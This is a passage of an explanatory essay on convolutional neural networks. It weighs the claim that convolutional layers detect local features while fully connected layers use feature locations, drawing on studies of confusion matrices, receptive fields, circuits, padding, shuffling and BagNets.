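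Fully connected layers may still contribute something extra. *Characterizing Inter-Layer Functional Mappings of Deep Learning Models* (2019) measures how far training increases the separation between pairs of CIFAR-10 classes in each layer of a CNN. With the true labels, the separation changed significantly in the third and fourth convolutional layers. By the fully connected layers, it changed significantly in every case, even when the supposed classes came from the same distribution. The paper attributes that separation to memorising the training images. A fall in confusion at a fully connected layer is therefore hard to interpret unless it also appears on new images.

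Lee could have tested the effect of depth with the ResNet44 but reports no confusion matrices for it. If confusion fell from block to block in that network, convolutional layers would be enough to explain the drop. The digit-9 result comes from one small network, with no repeated training runs and no comparison network without convolutions.

### Groups of classes before single classes

Other researchers have used confusion matrices to describe how finely layers distinguish classes. In *Do Convolutional Neural Networks Learn Class Hierarchy?*, Alsallakh, Jourabloo and colleagues (2017) examined the mistakes of several CNNs on ImageNet's 1,000 classes. They reordered the rows and columns of each confusion matrix so that often-confused classes were adjacent. More than 98% of the mistakes then fell into two blocks, one for natural objects such as plants and animals and one for artefacts such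 as vehicles and devices. If the mistakes were random and the blocks equal in size, the figure would be about 50%.

Reordering a matrix to find blocks can exaggerate them, but Alsallakh and colleagues found the same grouping when they arranged the classes by WordNet, a hierarchy of nouns that the networks had not used in training. A later paper, *What can we learn from misclassified ImageNet images?* (2022), provides similar evidence. It sorts 253 ImageNet classes into ten broad groups, such as birds, boats and fungi, and reports that a ResNet-18 places 96.52% of images in the right group on average.

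To find where in the network the groups become separable, Alsallakh and colleagues trained a linear classifier on each layer's activity and made a confusion matrix from its predictions. Early layers separated the broad groups almost as well as the output layer did, but separating similar classes within a group, such as dog breeds, required deeper layers. They saw a related pattern in single units of GoogLeNet, another ImageNet network. No unit in an early convolutional layer responded specifically to wheeled vehicles, but several units in a later convolutional layer did.

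The order also appears during training. AlexNet's confusion matrix showed the two main blocks after a single pass through the training images, and smaller blocks emerged in the second. Fröhlich and colleagues later measured this with the assortativity coefficient, a statistic from network science. Let $E_{uv}$ be the share of all confusion in which a class from group $u$ is taken for one from group $v$. The coefficient is

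$$r = \frac{\sum_u E_{uu} - \sum_u a_u b_u}{1 - \sum_u a_u b_u}$$

where $a_u$ is the share of confusion that starts in group $u$ and $b_u$ the share that ends there. It is 1 if all confusion stays within groups and 0 if groups make no difference. For two groups with equal shares and 90% of confusion inside them, $r = (0.9 - 0.5)/(1 - 0.5) = 0.8$.

Fröhlich and colleagues found a fairly high coefficient for natural against man-made classes after one pass through the data, when their ResNet-50 was right only 3.14% of the time. The coefficient rose further during training. For CIFAR-100's own 20 narrower groups, it stayed low in all layers, though it was higher in deeper ones. Fröhlich and colleagues acknowledge that some of the difference comes from the sizes of the groups. CIFAR-100's groups are also a poor standard for comparison, since they divide mammals by size and habit.

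Lee's results fit this description of layers as well as they fit Lee's own. The digits 4 and 9 can look almost the same, and this pair has a high index in every matrix Lee shows, while the general difficulty with 9 disappears earlier. On this reading, the first fully connected layer separates 9 from less similar digits because it is the third of four layers, not because of its connections, and the last layer is left to make the finest distinction.

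Alsallakh and colleagues also changed AlexNet to suit the roles they had inferred for its layers. They added branches to the convolutional layers that required the first layer to sort images into three broad groups and later layers to sort them into more groups. They removed the branches after training, so the final network was the same size as the original.

| Network | Correct class not ranked first | Correct class not in the top five |
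|---|---|---|
| Standard AlexNet | 42.6% | 19.6% |
| AlexNet trained with group branches | 34.33% | 13.02% |

This is stronger evidence than a confusion matrix alone because it tested a prediction that could have failed. It shows that training layers to separate groups is useful, but it doesn't quite show that layers in an ordinary network separate them. Alsallakh and colleagues credited the whole gain to the class hierarchy. But they also noted that the branches send error signals directly to early layers, which makes deep networks easier to train. Branches with arbitrary groups of classes might have provided some of that benefit.

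More depth did not always help. For simple classes such as ping-pong balls, GoogLeNet was less accurate than the shallower AlexNet, and a linear classifier on GoogLeNet's intermediate features was more accurate than the network's own output. The steady progression from broad groups to single classes therefore holds only on average.

### Why two classes are confused

Lee attributed the trouble with 9 to the features it shares with other digits. This is plausible, since a 9 has a loop like an 8 and a downward stroke like a 7. But a 6 also has a loop and an 8 has two, so shared features alone don't explain why 9 stands out. Lee did not measure how many features any digit shares with the rest.

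Classes that don't look alike can still be confused because of what else is in the photograph. In the second group of layers in Fröhlich and colleagues' ResNet-50, flatfish were often mistaken for men, but not the reverse. The confusion arose because many of the flatfish photographs show an angler holding up the catch. It went only one way because photographs of men rarely contain a flatfish. *From ImageNet to Image Classification* (2020) similarly attributes some of the blocks in ImageNet confusion matrices to objects that often appear together.

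Color can also cause confusion between classes. Fröhlich and colleagues noticed that their network often confused maples with oaks, and that the maples in the training images tended to have red or yellow leaves. They recolored five pictures of each tree. The network then correctly classified one maple it had previously called an oak, and it consistently gave the recolored oaks lower scores for "oak". Ten images is a small sample, but recoloring them tested the suspected cause directly, whereas a confusion matrix can only suggest one.

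MNIST digits have no background or colour, so neither explanation applies to Lee's 9s. Another possible explanation is that people write 9 in more varied ways than other digits, for instance with a straight or curved tail. This would spread out the activity patterns for 9 and raise the index even if 9 shared no features with any other digit.

To test Lee's explanation, one could measure confusion filter by filter. Xu, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Understanding convolutional neural networks via discriminant feature analysis*, did this for the last convolutional layer of CaffeNet, a version of AlexNet, in a system that detects objects in photographs. (They are a different team from the one behind *DeepObfuscation*.) For each filter they took the highest response anywhere in the region containing an object. They then compared the responses to one class, with mean $m_0$ and standard deviation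 $\sigma_0$, with the responses to all other classes, with mean $m_1$ and standard deviation $\sigma_1$. Treating both sets as bell curves, they set a threshold $t$ halfway between the means and added the two kinds of error:

$$Q = \underbrace{\int_{-\infty}^{t} N(m_0,\sigma_0)}_{\text{objects missed}} + \underbrace{\int_{t}^{\infty} N(m_1,\sigma_1)}_{\text{false alarms}}, \qquad t = \frac{m_0+m_1}{2}$$

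$Q$ is 1 if the means coincide. If the standard deviations are equal, $Q$ is about 0.32 when the means are two standard deviations apart and about 0.05 when they are four apart. The Gaussian confusion measure uses the class that gives the filter its lowest $Q$. It scales $Q$ and the mean response $m_0$ by their respective averages over all the filters, then divides the scaled $Q$ by the scaled $m_0$. A low score means the filter responds strongly to one class and weakly to the rest.

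Unlike Lee's index, $Q$ estimates an error rate and compares the distance between classes with the spread within them. It needs no stored patterns and does not depend on how many images are nearly identical. However, it is limited to one filter at a time.

In one layer of CaffeNet, Xu and colleagues found that 28 of 256 filters singled out one class. Another 64 responded to several related classes, such as a wheel detector active for both bicycles and motorbikes, and the remaining 164 were more generic. A larger network had 46 single-class filters, which the researchers took as a reason for its better performance. But it had 512 filters in that layer, so the share was slightly lower, at 9% compared with 11% in CaffeNet.

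The same method, applied to the digit network, would give each of the 50 filters in the second convolutional layer a value of $Q$ for each digit. If Lee is right about shared features, the filters that respond most to 9s should also respond to many other digits, more so than the filters that respond most to 6s or 8s.

### From wide reach to the use of locations

Even if the index did measure confusion, and the confusion over 9 did come from shared features, the first fully connected layer wouldn't necessarily resolve it by using locations. Its units receive all 800 values from the convolutional part, so they can use both which features are present and where each one is. A 9 might differ from a 7 simply because it has a loop, wherever the loop is. Locations would be needed for a distinction like the one between a 9 and a 6, if what separates them is that the 9's loop is at the top.

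Combining features can considerably reduce confusion, even without information about their locations. Xu and colleagues tested this with three CaffeNet filters that respond to the tail, window and head of a car. Each alone often responded to other objects, such as birds or buses. For a group of filters, they defined an ideal point as the highest response each filter reached on any image, then calculated what share of the 200 images closest to that point were cars. The share was 54% for the first filter, 86% for two and 90% for all three. They kept only each filter's highest response, so the calculation contained no information about where in the region the tail or window was. However, the detection system had already framed the object, so the result doesn't show that location is unimportant for finding a car in a larger scene.

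There is also a problem with Lee's explanation that the convolutional layers confuse 9 with other digits because each filter covers only a small area. The library network for a convolutional layer receives every value in every feature map, always in the same order, so it has access to the loop at the top of a 9, the stroke below it and the positions of both. In the digit network, the library network for the second pooling layer would receive exactly the same 800 values as the first fully connected layer. If its predictions are less certain, the limited reach of the filters can't be the direct reason.

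The difference must come from how those values are used. Cosine similarity weights all 800 equally, while the fully connected layer can learn to give a large weight to an informative feature and almost none to one that varies from writer to writer. So a real fall in confusion would be evidence that the fully connected layer puts the information into a more convenient form, at least for a similarity comparison. It would not show whether the useful weights depend on position. Testing that would require comparing the weights a unit gives the same feature at different positions, or changing the features' positions and observing the output.

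A linear probe on the 800 values would be a useful comparison because it also learns a weight for each value. If the confusion over 9 disappeared with the probe, the second convolutional layer's output would already contain the information needed to make the distinction, and Lee's result would partly reflect the weakness of an unweighted comparison. Alain and Bengio's probe errors show a small irregularity at the first fully connected layer, which gives some reason to suspect this.

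Lee suggests uses for the confusion matrices that could also test the proposed roles. If a convolutional layer's library network can't separate two classes, Lee recommends giving that layer more filters. If a fully connected layer performs poorly, Lee recommends retraining it with the rest of the network fixed, or adding more fully connected layers. If the proposed roles are right, extra filters should help most with digits that differ in their local features, and extra fully connected layers should help most with digits that differ mainly in how the same features are arranged. Lee reports neither experiment, so on Lindsay's scale the roles are specific enough to guide an experiment, but no experiment has confirmed them.

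## Whether convolutional layers only detect local features

Lee's argument relies on the claim that convolutional units depend on small regions of the image, which would leave fully connected layers to relate distant features. In the digit network, the claim fits the first convolutional layer much better than the second. A unit after the second pooling step can depend on a 16-by-16-pixel region of the 28-by-28 image. That region covers most of a digit, including the loop of a 9 and the start of the stroke below it.

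Receptive fields grow with every layer, and faster after each pooling step, so in the late layers of a deep CNN they are often larger than the image. But a pixel inside a unit's receptive field may have almost no effect on that unit.

### The effective receptive field

Luo, Li and colleagues (2017) measured a pixel's influence on a unit in *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*. They used the derivative $\partial y/\partial x$, the rate at which the unit's output $y$ changes with the pixel $x$. The effective receptive field is the region where this influence isn't negligible. It is smaller than the theoretical receptive field because pixels near the centre have more paths through the network to the unit than pixels near the edge.

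When three layers of filters, each three wide with all weights equal to 1, process a single row of pixels, a unit in the last layer has a receptive field seven pixels wide. From left to right, these pixels have 1, 3, 6, 7, 6, 3 and 1 routes to the unit. In two dimensions, the horizontal and vertical counts multiply, so the central pixel has 49 routes and each corner pixel has one.

With more layers, the influence approaches a bell curve. For $n$ layers of filters $k$ wide, equal weights and no pooling, its standard deviation is

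$$\sigma = \sqrt{\frac{n(k^2-1)}{12}}$$

The theoretical field is $n(k-1)+1$ pixels wide, so it grows in proportion to depth, while $\sigma$ grows only with the square root of depth. For 3 × 3 filters, this gives:

| Layers | Theoretical width | Width within two standard deviations of the centre | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 11 | 7.3 | 66% |
| 20 | 41 | 14.6 | 36% |
| 80 | 161 | 29.2 | 18% |

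*How deep convolutional neural networks lose spatial information with training* (2022) compares the spread of a pixel's influence through the layers to diffusion. Each layer adds a random step, and these steps partly cancel out.

The formula assumes that every layer has the same weights, but Luo and colleagues found nearly the same growth in networks with random weights and ReLUs. Subsampling enlarges the effective field, and the skip connections of a ResNet shrink it. In a ResNet that labels street scenes, training increased the diameter of the effective field of the last convolutional units from about 100 pixels to almost 150. Their theoretical field was 505 pixels wide.

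In *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs*, Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015) measured how large an area of an image affects each unit in two networks with AlexNet's architecture. For each unit, they took the images that activated it most, covered a small patch of each image at about 5,000 different positions, and recorded how the unit's activity changed. In the network trained on photographs of places, units after the first pooling step depended on a region 17.8 pixels wide on average, close to the theoretical maximum of 19 pixels. After the last pooling step, the average width was 72 pixels, well below the theoretical 195 but still about a third of the width of a 224-pixel image.

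The gap also matters in work outside classification. *Bigger Isn't Always Better* (2025), a paper on reconstructing medical images, notes that the output of its shallowest network depends on considerably fewer pixels than the theoretical 49 × 49.

The digit network is too shallow for a unit's effective receptive field to be much smaller than its full one. With equal weights, and with pooling treated as averaging, the same kind of calculation gives a standard deviation of about 3.4 pixels for a unit after the second pooling step. Two standard deviations on either side of the center span about 13 of the receptive field's 16 pixels. Lee's claim about reach is therefore weakest for the layer just before the fully connected ones.

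### Building a car detector from its parts

A unit with a wide receptive field could still respond only to a texture that fills that field. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) examined the weights between individual units in the ImageNet network InceptionV1 (GoogLeNet) to find out what the units compute. In *Zoom In*, they call a group of connected features and the weights between them a circuit.

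*Zoom In: An Introduction to Circuits* describes a car detector in a convolutional layer in the later half of the network. The detector draws on units in earlier layers, some of which respond to windows and others to wheels. A summary of the essay lists the car body as a third part. Each connection between two feature maps is a small grid of weights, one for each relative position. The car detector's activation increases when windows appear at the top of the grid and wheels at the bottom.

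For example, a filter could add 1 for a window in its top row, 1 for a wheel in its bottom row, and 0 for everything else, with a bias of −1.5. A window above a wheel then gives $\mathrm{ReLU}(1+1-1.5) = 0.5$, while a wheel above a window gives $\mathrm{ReLU}(0+0-1.5) = 0$, although both parts are present. The unit combines the parts according to their relative position, which is the job Lee assigned to fully connected layers.

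A second circuit detects dog heads across four layers. In three of them, one set of units detects heads facing left, another detects heads facing right, and each set inhibits the other. Units in a later layer respond to heads facing either way. Some units in the circuit detect a head with a neck, but only if the head is on the correct side of the neck. Olah and colleagues point out that training could have produced a much simpler detector, such as a unit that responds to any jumble of eyes, fur and snout.

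The evidence is strongest for a simpler case, units that detect curves with a radius of about 60 pixels. These units receive positive weights from detectors of smaller curves, arranged like tangents along the larger curve. Olah and colleagues tested the units with artificial curves and rotated photographs. They also set the weights by hand to match their explanation, and the resulting units behaved much like the originals. In the essay, they report no such reconstruction for the car detector, and they leave it to later work to test the dog-head circuit by editing its weights.

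### Object detectors without object labels

Zhou and colleagues trained their second network on 2.4 million photographs of 205 kinds of scene, such as bedrooms and art galleries. The labels named only the scene, not the objects in it. For each unit, the researchers showed online workers the 60 images that activated it most strongly, with the relevant regions marked. The workers named a common theme, picked out the images that didn't fit, and placed the theme on a scale from simple elements and colours to objects and whole scenes.

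In every layer, about 60% of units had a theme that fitted more than 75% of their images. Early layers had more units that detected simple elements and colours, and later convolutional layers had more that detected objects and scenes. After the last pooling step, which comes before any fully connected layer, 141 of the 256 units detected objects, including 15 for buildings, nine for people and six for different types of lamp.

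The objects that emerged were mostly those that help tell scenes apart. The number of units that detected an object had a correlation of 0.84 with the number of scene categories for which that object was the most informative, but only 0.54 with how often the object appeared in the photographs. Training on scenes thus appears to have led convolutional units to detect objects that are useful for recognising scenes.

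The whole network also relied on those objects, at least in some cases. Zhou and colleagues removed objects from photographs one at a time, for as long as the network still gave the right answer. The bed was among the objects left in 87% of the bedroom photographs. This shows that the bed in the image mattered to the network, but not that any particular bed unit did.

The label "object detector" can be misleading because it is based on the images that activate a unit most. A unit can respond to beds in all 60 of those images and still miss many other beds. Zhou and colleagues checked some units against photographs in which people had outlined every object. Average precision was 81.1% for a bed unit, 47.6% for a mountain unit and 12.7% for a wardrobe unit.

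### Masking parts of a dog's face

Eyes and noses have a fairly fixed arrangement in a face, but no part of a CNN has the explicit task of matching the left eye in one photograph with the left eye in another. Zeiler and Fergus tested whether their AlexNet-type network does so anyway. They took five photographs of dogs facing the camera, masked the same part of the face in each, and recorded how the activity at a layer changed:

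$$\epsilon_i = x_i - \tilde{x}_i$$

Here $x_i$ is the activity pattern for photograph $i$ and $\tilde{x}_i$ the pattern after masking. For each pair of photographs, they compared the signs of the changes and counted the units where the signs differed. If masking the left eye raises and lowers the same units in every dog, the score is low. The scores are given here as shares of units:

| Masked region | Layer 5 (convolutional) | Layer 7 (fully connected) |
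|---|---|---|
| Right eye | 0.067 ± 0.007 | 0.069 ± 0.015 |
| Left eye | 0.069 ± 0.007 | 0.068 ± 0.013 |
| Nose | 0.079 ± 0.017 | 0.069 ± 0.011 |
| Random region | 0.107 ± 0.017 | 0.073 ± 0.014 |

At layer 5, masking an eye or a nose had a more consistent effect than masking a random region, so the convolutional layers seem to treat the same part similarly in different dogs. At layer 7, the differences between masking these parts and masking random regions are well within the margins of error. Zeiler and Fergus suggest that the later layers may be distinguishing between breeds. In this small test, it is easier to see parts being matched in a convolutional layer than in a fully connected one, which one would not expect from the usual division of roles.

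The result is tentative because it rests on only five photographs, and it may have a simpler explanation. Layer 5 keeps a separate value for each position. If the five faces filled the frame in much the same way, masking the left eyes would have covered nearly the same place in each image, while the random masks may have fallen in different places. A better control would mask the same arbitrary position in all five photographs.

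Another of Zeiler and Fergus's tests shows why a strong response is a poor guide to what a network uses to classify an image. They slid a grey square across a photograph of a car and measured how it changed the most active feature map in layer 5 and the network's classification. The feature map responded most to text on the car, but the classification depended most on the wheel.

### Position information from the image border

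A convolutional layer applies the same weights everywhere, so a unit's value should depend on what is in its receptive field and not on where that field lies, except at the border in the many networks that use zero padding. These networks surround each map with zeros so that the output keeps the size of the input. A filter that overlaps these zeros gives a different value from one that doesn't.

A row of seven pixels, all with the value 1, passes through three convolutional layers. Each layer adds a zero at both ends of its input and applies a filter with three weights of 1. The first layer gives 2, 3, 3, 3, 3, 3, 2. The second gives 5, 8, 9, 9, 9, 8, 5, and the third gives 13, 22, 26, 27, 26, 22, 13. The original row contains no pattern, but after three layers each distance from the nearest border has its own value. Filters with unequal weights could also distinguish left from right.

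Islam, Jia and Bruce (2020), in *How Much Position Information Do Convolutional Neural Networks Encode?*, tested whether a VGG-16 and a 152-layer ResNet trained on ImageNet encode position. They froze the convolutional layers and trained a readout, a single 3 × 3 convolution without padding, on feature maps from five depths. The readout's target was the same for every photograph, a gradient that brightens steadily from one side of the image to the other. They scored the readout by the rank correlation between its output and this target, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no relation.

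A readout trained directly on the pixels scored 0.012, compared with 0.742 for VGG-16 and 0.933 for the ResNet. The content of the photographs can't explain these scores, since an entirely black image gave 0.751 for VGG-16 and 0.987 for the ResNet. When Islam and colleagues trained readouts on one block of VGG-16 at a time, the score rose from 0.101 at the first block to 0.657 at the last. Later blocks have more feature maps, which gives the readout more inputs, but the last two blocks have the same number and the score still rose from 0.610 to 0.657.

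Removing the padding from the trained VGG-16 lowered the score from 0.742 to 0.381. Adding two rings of zero padding to the readout that took only pixels as input raised its score from 0.012 to 0.397, so padding alone can supply some position information.

Kayhan and van Gemert (2020), in *On Translation Invariance in CNNs*, showed that a very small convolutional network can learn to detect where a picture sits within a larger image. They placed the same picture in either the top left or bottom right corner. A network with one 5 × 5 filter, followed by a ReLU and a step that kept only the highest value in the feature map, learned to tell the two positions apart perfectly.

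Suppose an image has a single bright pixel and only the bottom right weight of the filter is nonzero. To bring that weight over a pixel in the top left corner, the filter's centre would have to lie outside the image, where the network computes no output. The filter therefore never responds to a pixel there, but it does respond to one in the bottom right corner.

Stacked layers carry the effect of the image border inwards. Kayhan and van Gemert added black margins of increasing width around their images, and a ResNet-18 could still identify the position with a margin of 128 pixels. That is farther than any pixel in a standard 224 × 224 image is from a border, since the maximum is 112 pixels. A network with receptive fields limited to 33 pixels failed far from the border.

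Their second experiment tested whether networks rely on position when they have an alternative. Each image contained a red block and a green block, and the network had to say which was on the left. In training, images with red on the left had both blocks near the top, and the others had both near the bottom. One test set kept this pairing of order and height, and the other reversed it. The four-layer networks again kept only the highest value in each final map. "Full" padding adds enough zeros that every filter weight is applied to every pixel, and "circular" padding fills the border with pixels from the opposite side of the image.

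| Border handling | Accuracy with the same link (%) | Accuracy with the link reversed (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No padding | 100.0 | 0.2 |
| Ordinary zero padding | 99.8 | 8.4 |
| Circular padding | 73.7 | 73.7 |
| Full zero padding | 89.7 | 89.7 |

The networks in the first two rows had learned to answer by height, so reversing the link made them almost always wrong. The network in the last row had no access to height because it used full padding, and its final step discarded all positions. It still answered correctly 89.7% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, so its convolutional layers must have detected that one colour was to the left of the other.

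The result without padding seems to conflict with *Position, Padding and Predictions* (Islam, Kowal and colleagues, 2021), which states that a network without padding can't encode position. The two studies measure different things, which may explain the disagreement. Without padding, every unit in a map applies the same calculation to a region entirely inside the image, so its position can't be determined from its value alone. But pixels near the border fall under fewer positions of the filter than pixels in the middle, so the filter can miss a pattern there that it would detect elsewhere, which changes the highest value in the map. The remaining 0.381 in the unpadded VGG-16 is harder to reconcile with the 2021 statement, though that network had learned its weights with padding.

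Position information can help or hurt. A VGG-16 trained from scratch to outline objects scored 23.1% with padding and 12.3% without on a measure of overlap with the correct outlines. But a ResNet-50 trained on only 50 images per ImageNet class was more accurate when full padding hid absolute position (31.1% against 26.4%). Kayhan and van Gemert recommend hiding it when data are scarce, because a network may otherwise learn accidental links between classes and positions in the image.

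### Units with several meanings

Early convolutional layers do detect local features. First-layer filters cover a few pixels and respond to edges or colours. In Zeiler and Fergus's network, the second layer responds to corners and to edges combined with colours, and the third to textures such as mesh. Dog faces and entire objects appear only in the fourth and fifth layers. Some researchers also argue that CNNs rely mainly on texture, in which case a supposed dog detector might respond to fur. Olah and colleagues concede that the field lacks clear language for distinguishing an object detector from a texture detector that closely tracks the object.

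Many units are also polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. One unit in InceptionV1 responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Olah and colleagues found that it detects each of these separately rather than some subtle property they share. When a unit with five meanings feeds another with five meanings, the single weight between them stands for 25 possible connections, which makes it much harder to read a circuit from the weights.

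In the layer after the car detector, the network spreads the car feature over several units that mostly detect dogs, rather than keeping a pure car unit. Olah and colleagues call this superposition and think it saves units. Suppose dogs activate units 1 and 2, and cars activate units 2 and 3. Unit 2 alone is ambiguous, but the three units together are not, provided that dogs and cars rarely appear in the same image. A label such as "dog detector" may thus describe only part of what a unit does.

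Researchers have since returned to InceptionV1 with sparse autoencoders, which are auxiliary networks that break a layer's activity down into features spread across units. A sparse autoencoder approximates an activity vector $x$ as

$$x \approx b + \sum_i f_i\, d_i$$

where each $d_i$ is a fixed pattern across the units, $f_i$ is its strength for the current input, and $b$ is a constant vector. Training penalises or limits the number of non-zero strengths, so each input has to be explained by a few patterns. In the example above, one pattern could cover units 1 and 2 and another units 2 and 3.

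Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, applied the method to the network's early layers. The known family of curve detectors had gaps, and the autoencoders found additional curve detectors, not visible in any single unit, that filled some of them. They also split some polysemantic units into features with clearer meanings. These results support the original account of curve detection but show that counting single units can miss features. For example, Xu and colleagues' count of 28 single-class filters among 256 would leave out any class that the layer represents only across several filters.

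A feature found this way is still the product of a readout, so finding it doesn't show that later layers use it. The method can, however, show how features are distributed within a layer. InceptionV1's composite layers have parallel branches with filters of different sizes. Bozoukov (2025), in *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders*, limited the number of active features to a fixed $k$ and reported specialised features in the 5 × 5 branches of five later layers, and in the 1 × 1 branches of two of those layers. If features do specialise by branch, assigning a single role to a whole convolutional layer would hide the differences between its branches.

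## Whether fully connected layers use the locations of features

Suppose one class of images has a circle above a bar, and another has the bar above the circle. Both classes contain the same parts, so a network can tell them apart only if at least one of its layers uses how the parts are arranged. If one class instead has a circle and a bar while the other has a cross and a dot, detecting the parts is enough. Whether Lee's claim that fully connected layers decide by the relative locations of features is true therefore depends on the classes as well as the layers.

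Even with the first pair of classes, the fully connected layers may have little left to compute. A convolutional unit whose receptive field covers both shapes can respond to "circle above bar" by itself, just as InceptionV1's car detector responds to windows above wheels. Later layers then need only detect whether this unit's feature map is active anywhere.

Fully connected layers certainly can use locations, because they have a separate weight for every position in every feature map. In the digit network, let $\bar w_{u,c}$ be the average of unit $u$'s 16 weights for map $c$, let $d_{u,c}(i,j)$ be each weight's deviation from that average, and let $\bar x_c$ be the average value in the map. The unit then computes

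$$z_u = b_u + \sum_{c=1}^{50}\Big(16\,\bar w_{u,c}\,\bar x_c + \sum_{i,j} d_{u,c}(i,j)\,x_c(i,j)\Big)$$

The first term in the brackets depends on how much of a feature the image contains, and the second on where the feature is. If all the deviations were zero, moving features around the map would not change the output. Training starts from random weights, so the deviations are practically never zero, and moving a feature nearly always changes the output a little. This doesn't show that the network needs the locations to classify images correctly, which an experimenter can only test by removing the location information and measuring the accuracy.

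### Classification without locations

*Analyzing the Performance of Multilayer Neural Networks for Object Recognition*, by Agrawal, Girshick and Malik, did this for the AlexNet-type network whose PASCAL readout scores appeared earlier. The network's fifth layer, the last convolutional one, outputs 256 feature maps of 6 × 6. One method kept only the highest value in each map, which reduced 9,216 values to 256. The other shuffled the 36 positions, in a new random order for each image. It moved all the maps of an image together, so features that had occurred at the same position stayed together. The researchers then trained linear classifiers on the altered activity. The scores are again mean average precision:

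| Layer | Intact | Positions shuffled | Highest values only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional 1 | 25.1 | 15.1 | 25.4 |
| Convolutional 2 | 45.3 | 32.9 | 40.1 |
| Convolutional 3 | 50.7 | 41.0 | 54.1 |
| Convolutional 4 | 54.5 | 45.2 | 57.0 |
| Convolutional 5 | 65.6 | 59.5 | 62.5 |
| Fully connected 6 | 71.7 | – | – |
| Fully connected 7 | 74.1 | – | – |

Shuffling lowered the first layer's score by two fifths, but the fifth layer's by less than a tenth. Keeping only the highest values lowered the fifth layer's score by about three points and raised the scores of the third and fourth. For the third layer, this reduced the classifier's inputs from 64,896 per image to 384, which probably helped because PASCAL has only about 5,000 training images and a classifier with fewer inputs is less able to memorise them. On ImageNet, keeping only the fifth layer's highest values lowered accuracy from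 43.2% to 41.5%.

In object detection, however, the same step lowered the fifth layer's score from 47.6 to 25.4. A detector has to draw a box around each object as well as name it. A box that fits a dog tightly and one that is much too wide can contain the same highest responses, so the detector needs locations to choose between them. Agrawal and colleagues concluded that location is critical for detection but matters little for classification.

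The classification result has two limits as evidence for Lee's claim. First, the linear classifiers replaced the network's own fully connected layers, so the experiment shows that a classifier can do without most of the location information, not that layer 6 ignores it. Layer 6 scores six points higher than the intact layer 5, and some of that gain could come from using locations. Second, the units in layer 5 already respond to fairly large regions of the image, and any arrangement that a unit detects within its region survives the shuffling.

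### Networks trained without locations

Fan, Xian and colleagues (2020), in *Analyzing the Dependency of ConvNets on Spatial Information*, trained whole networks whose later layers had no access to locations. Before each of these layers, they shuffled the positions in every feature map, using a new random order each time. Unlike Agrawal and colleagues, they shuffled each map separately, so features that had occurred at the same position no longer did.

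A VGG-16 has 13 convolutional layers. With shuffling in the last 30% of them, which is four layers, the results on CIFAR-100 were:

| Training | Test | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Intact | Intact | 74.10 |
| Shuffled | Shuffled | 74.07 |
| Shuffled | Intact | 73.74 |
| Intact | Shuffled | 23.49 |

The network trained in the ordinary way relied heavily on the order of positions, because shuffling them at test time lowered its accuracy by about 50 percentage points. But the order wasn't necessary, since a network that never had it lost only 0.03 points. The large drop may also exaggerate how much the ordinary network relied on locations. Shuffling each map separately destroys information about which features occur at the same position, and the network may use that information even if it doesn't matter where the position is.

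Shuffling the positions of features in the last seven layers, or about 53%, during both training and testing lowered accuracy by 2.66 points. With ten layers shuffled, accuracy was still 57.05%. Fan and colleagues also shuffled the order of the feature maps while keeping the positions within them. With ten layers altered this way, accuracy fell to 4.84%, so accuracy depended far more on which features were active than on where they were.

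A network can recognise some classes with very little information about how pixels or features are arranged. Shuffling all the pixels of an image leaves little except its mix of colours, yet when Fan and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on images shuffled this way, it classified 40.76% of such images correctly, compared with 1% for guessing among 100 classes.

CIFAR-100 images are small, however, which makes late shuffling a mild intervention. They measure 32 × 32 pixels, and the usual pooling steps of a VGG-16 reduce them to 2 × 2 before the last three convolutional layers, leaving only four positions to shuffle. On full-size ImageNet pictures, Fan and colleagues report results for a much smaller share of layers:

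| Network | Share of layers shuffled | Accuracy before (%) | Accuracy after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 8% | 72.96 | 73.51 |
| ResNet-50 | 6% | 75.47 | 74.68 |
| ResNet-152 | 2% | 77.66 | 76.64 |

In VGG-16, 8% is one convolutional layer. The claim that about a third of a network doesn't need the locations of features is therefore supported only by results on small images.

Fan and colleagues report 37.7 million parameters for their VGG-16. In the standard design, the first fully connected layer alone has 103 million, because it has separate weights for 49 positions in each of 512 maps. The lower total matches a version in which this layer receives only one value per map. The fully connected layers in that version would have had no locations to use even before any shuffling, so the shuffling tested the late convolutional layers. The unshuffled network still reached 72.96% on ImageNet,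 which is evidence that fully connected layers can work without locations.

Fan and colleagues' detection results agree with those of Agrawal and colleagues. Shuffling one late layer lowered a detector's mean average precision from 50% to 34%. The detector still named the right class about as often as before (73.7% of its predictions against 73.3%), but the share of correctly named objects with badly placed boxes doubled from 14.2% to 28.4%.

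### Adding up evidence from small patches

A network can also do without the arrangement of distant features from the start. Brendel and Bethge (2019), in *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*, built such networks and called them BagNets. A BagNet is a ResNet-50 in which 1 × 1 filters replace most of the 3 × 3 ones, so that no convolutional unit depends on a region wider than 9, 17 or 33 pixels. The network computes features $f(p)$ for each patch $p$, uses weights $v_c$ to turn them into evidence for class $c$, and averages this evidence over all $N$ patches:

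$$\ell_c = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{p} v_c \cdot f(p)$$

The order of the patches doesn't affect the average. Brendel and Bethge point out that five loose wheels would count as stronger evidence for a bicycle than a photograph of a real bicycle.

With 17-pixel patches, the network's top five answers included the correct class for 80.5% of ImageNet pictures, about the same as for AlexNet. With 33-pixel patches, each covering about 2% of the picture, the figure was 87.6%. An ordinary ResNet-50 reached 93.3% in *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks* (Hermann, Chen and Kornblith, 2019). Most of ImageNet therefore resembles the second pair of classes in the thought experiment, where each class has its own parts. Some of these parts don't belong to the object. For example, the BagNets often recognised the tench, a fish, by the fingers of the person holding it.

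BagNets show that a network can classify images without using the arrangement of features, but ordinary networks could still use it. To test whether they do, Brendel and Bethge masked widely spaced patches one at a time and added up the changes in a class's score. They compared this sum with the change from masking all the patches at once. The two should agree if each patch contributes independently, just as the interaction measure $I$ is zero when two effects add. In VGG-16, parts of an image more than 30 pixels apart interacted little, but interactions were stronger in deeper networks.

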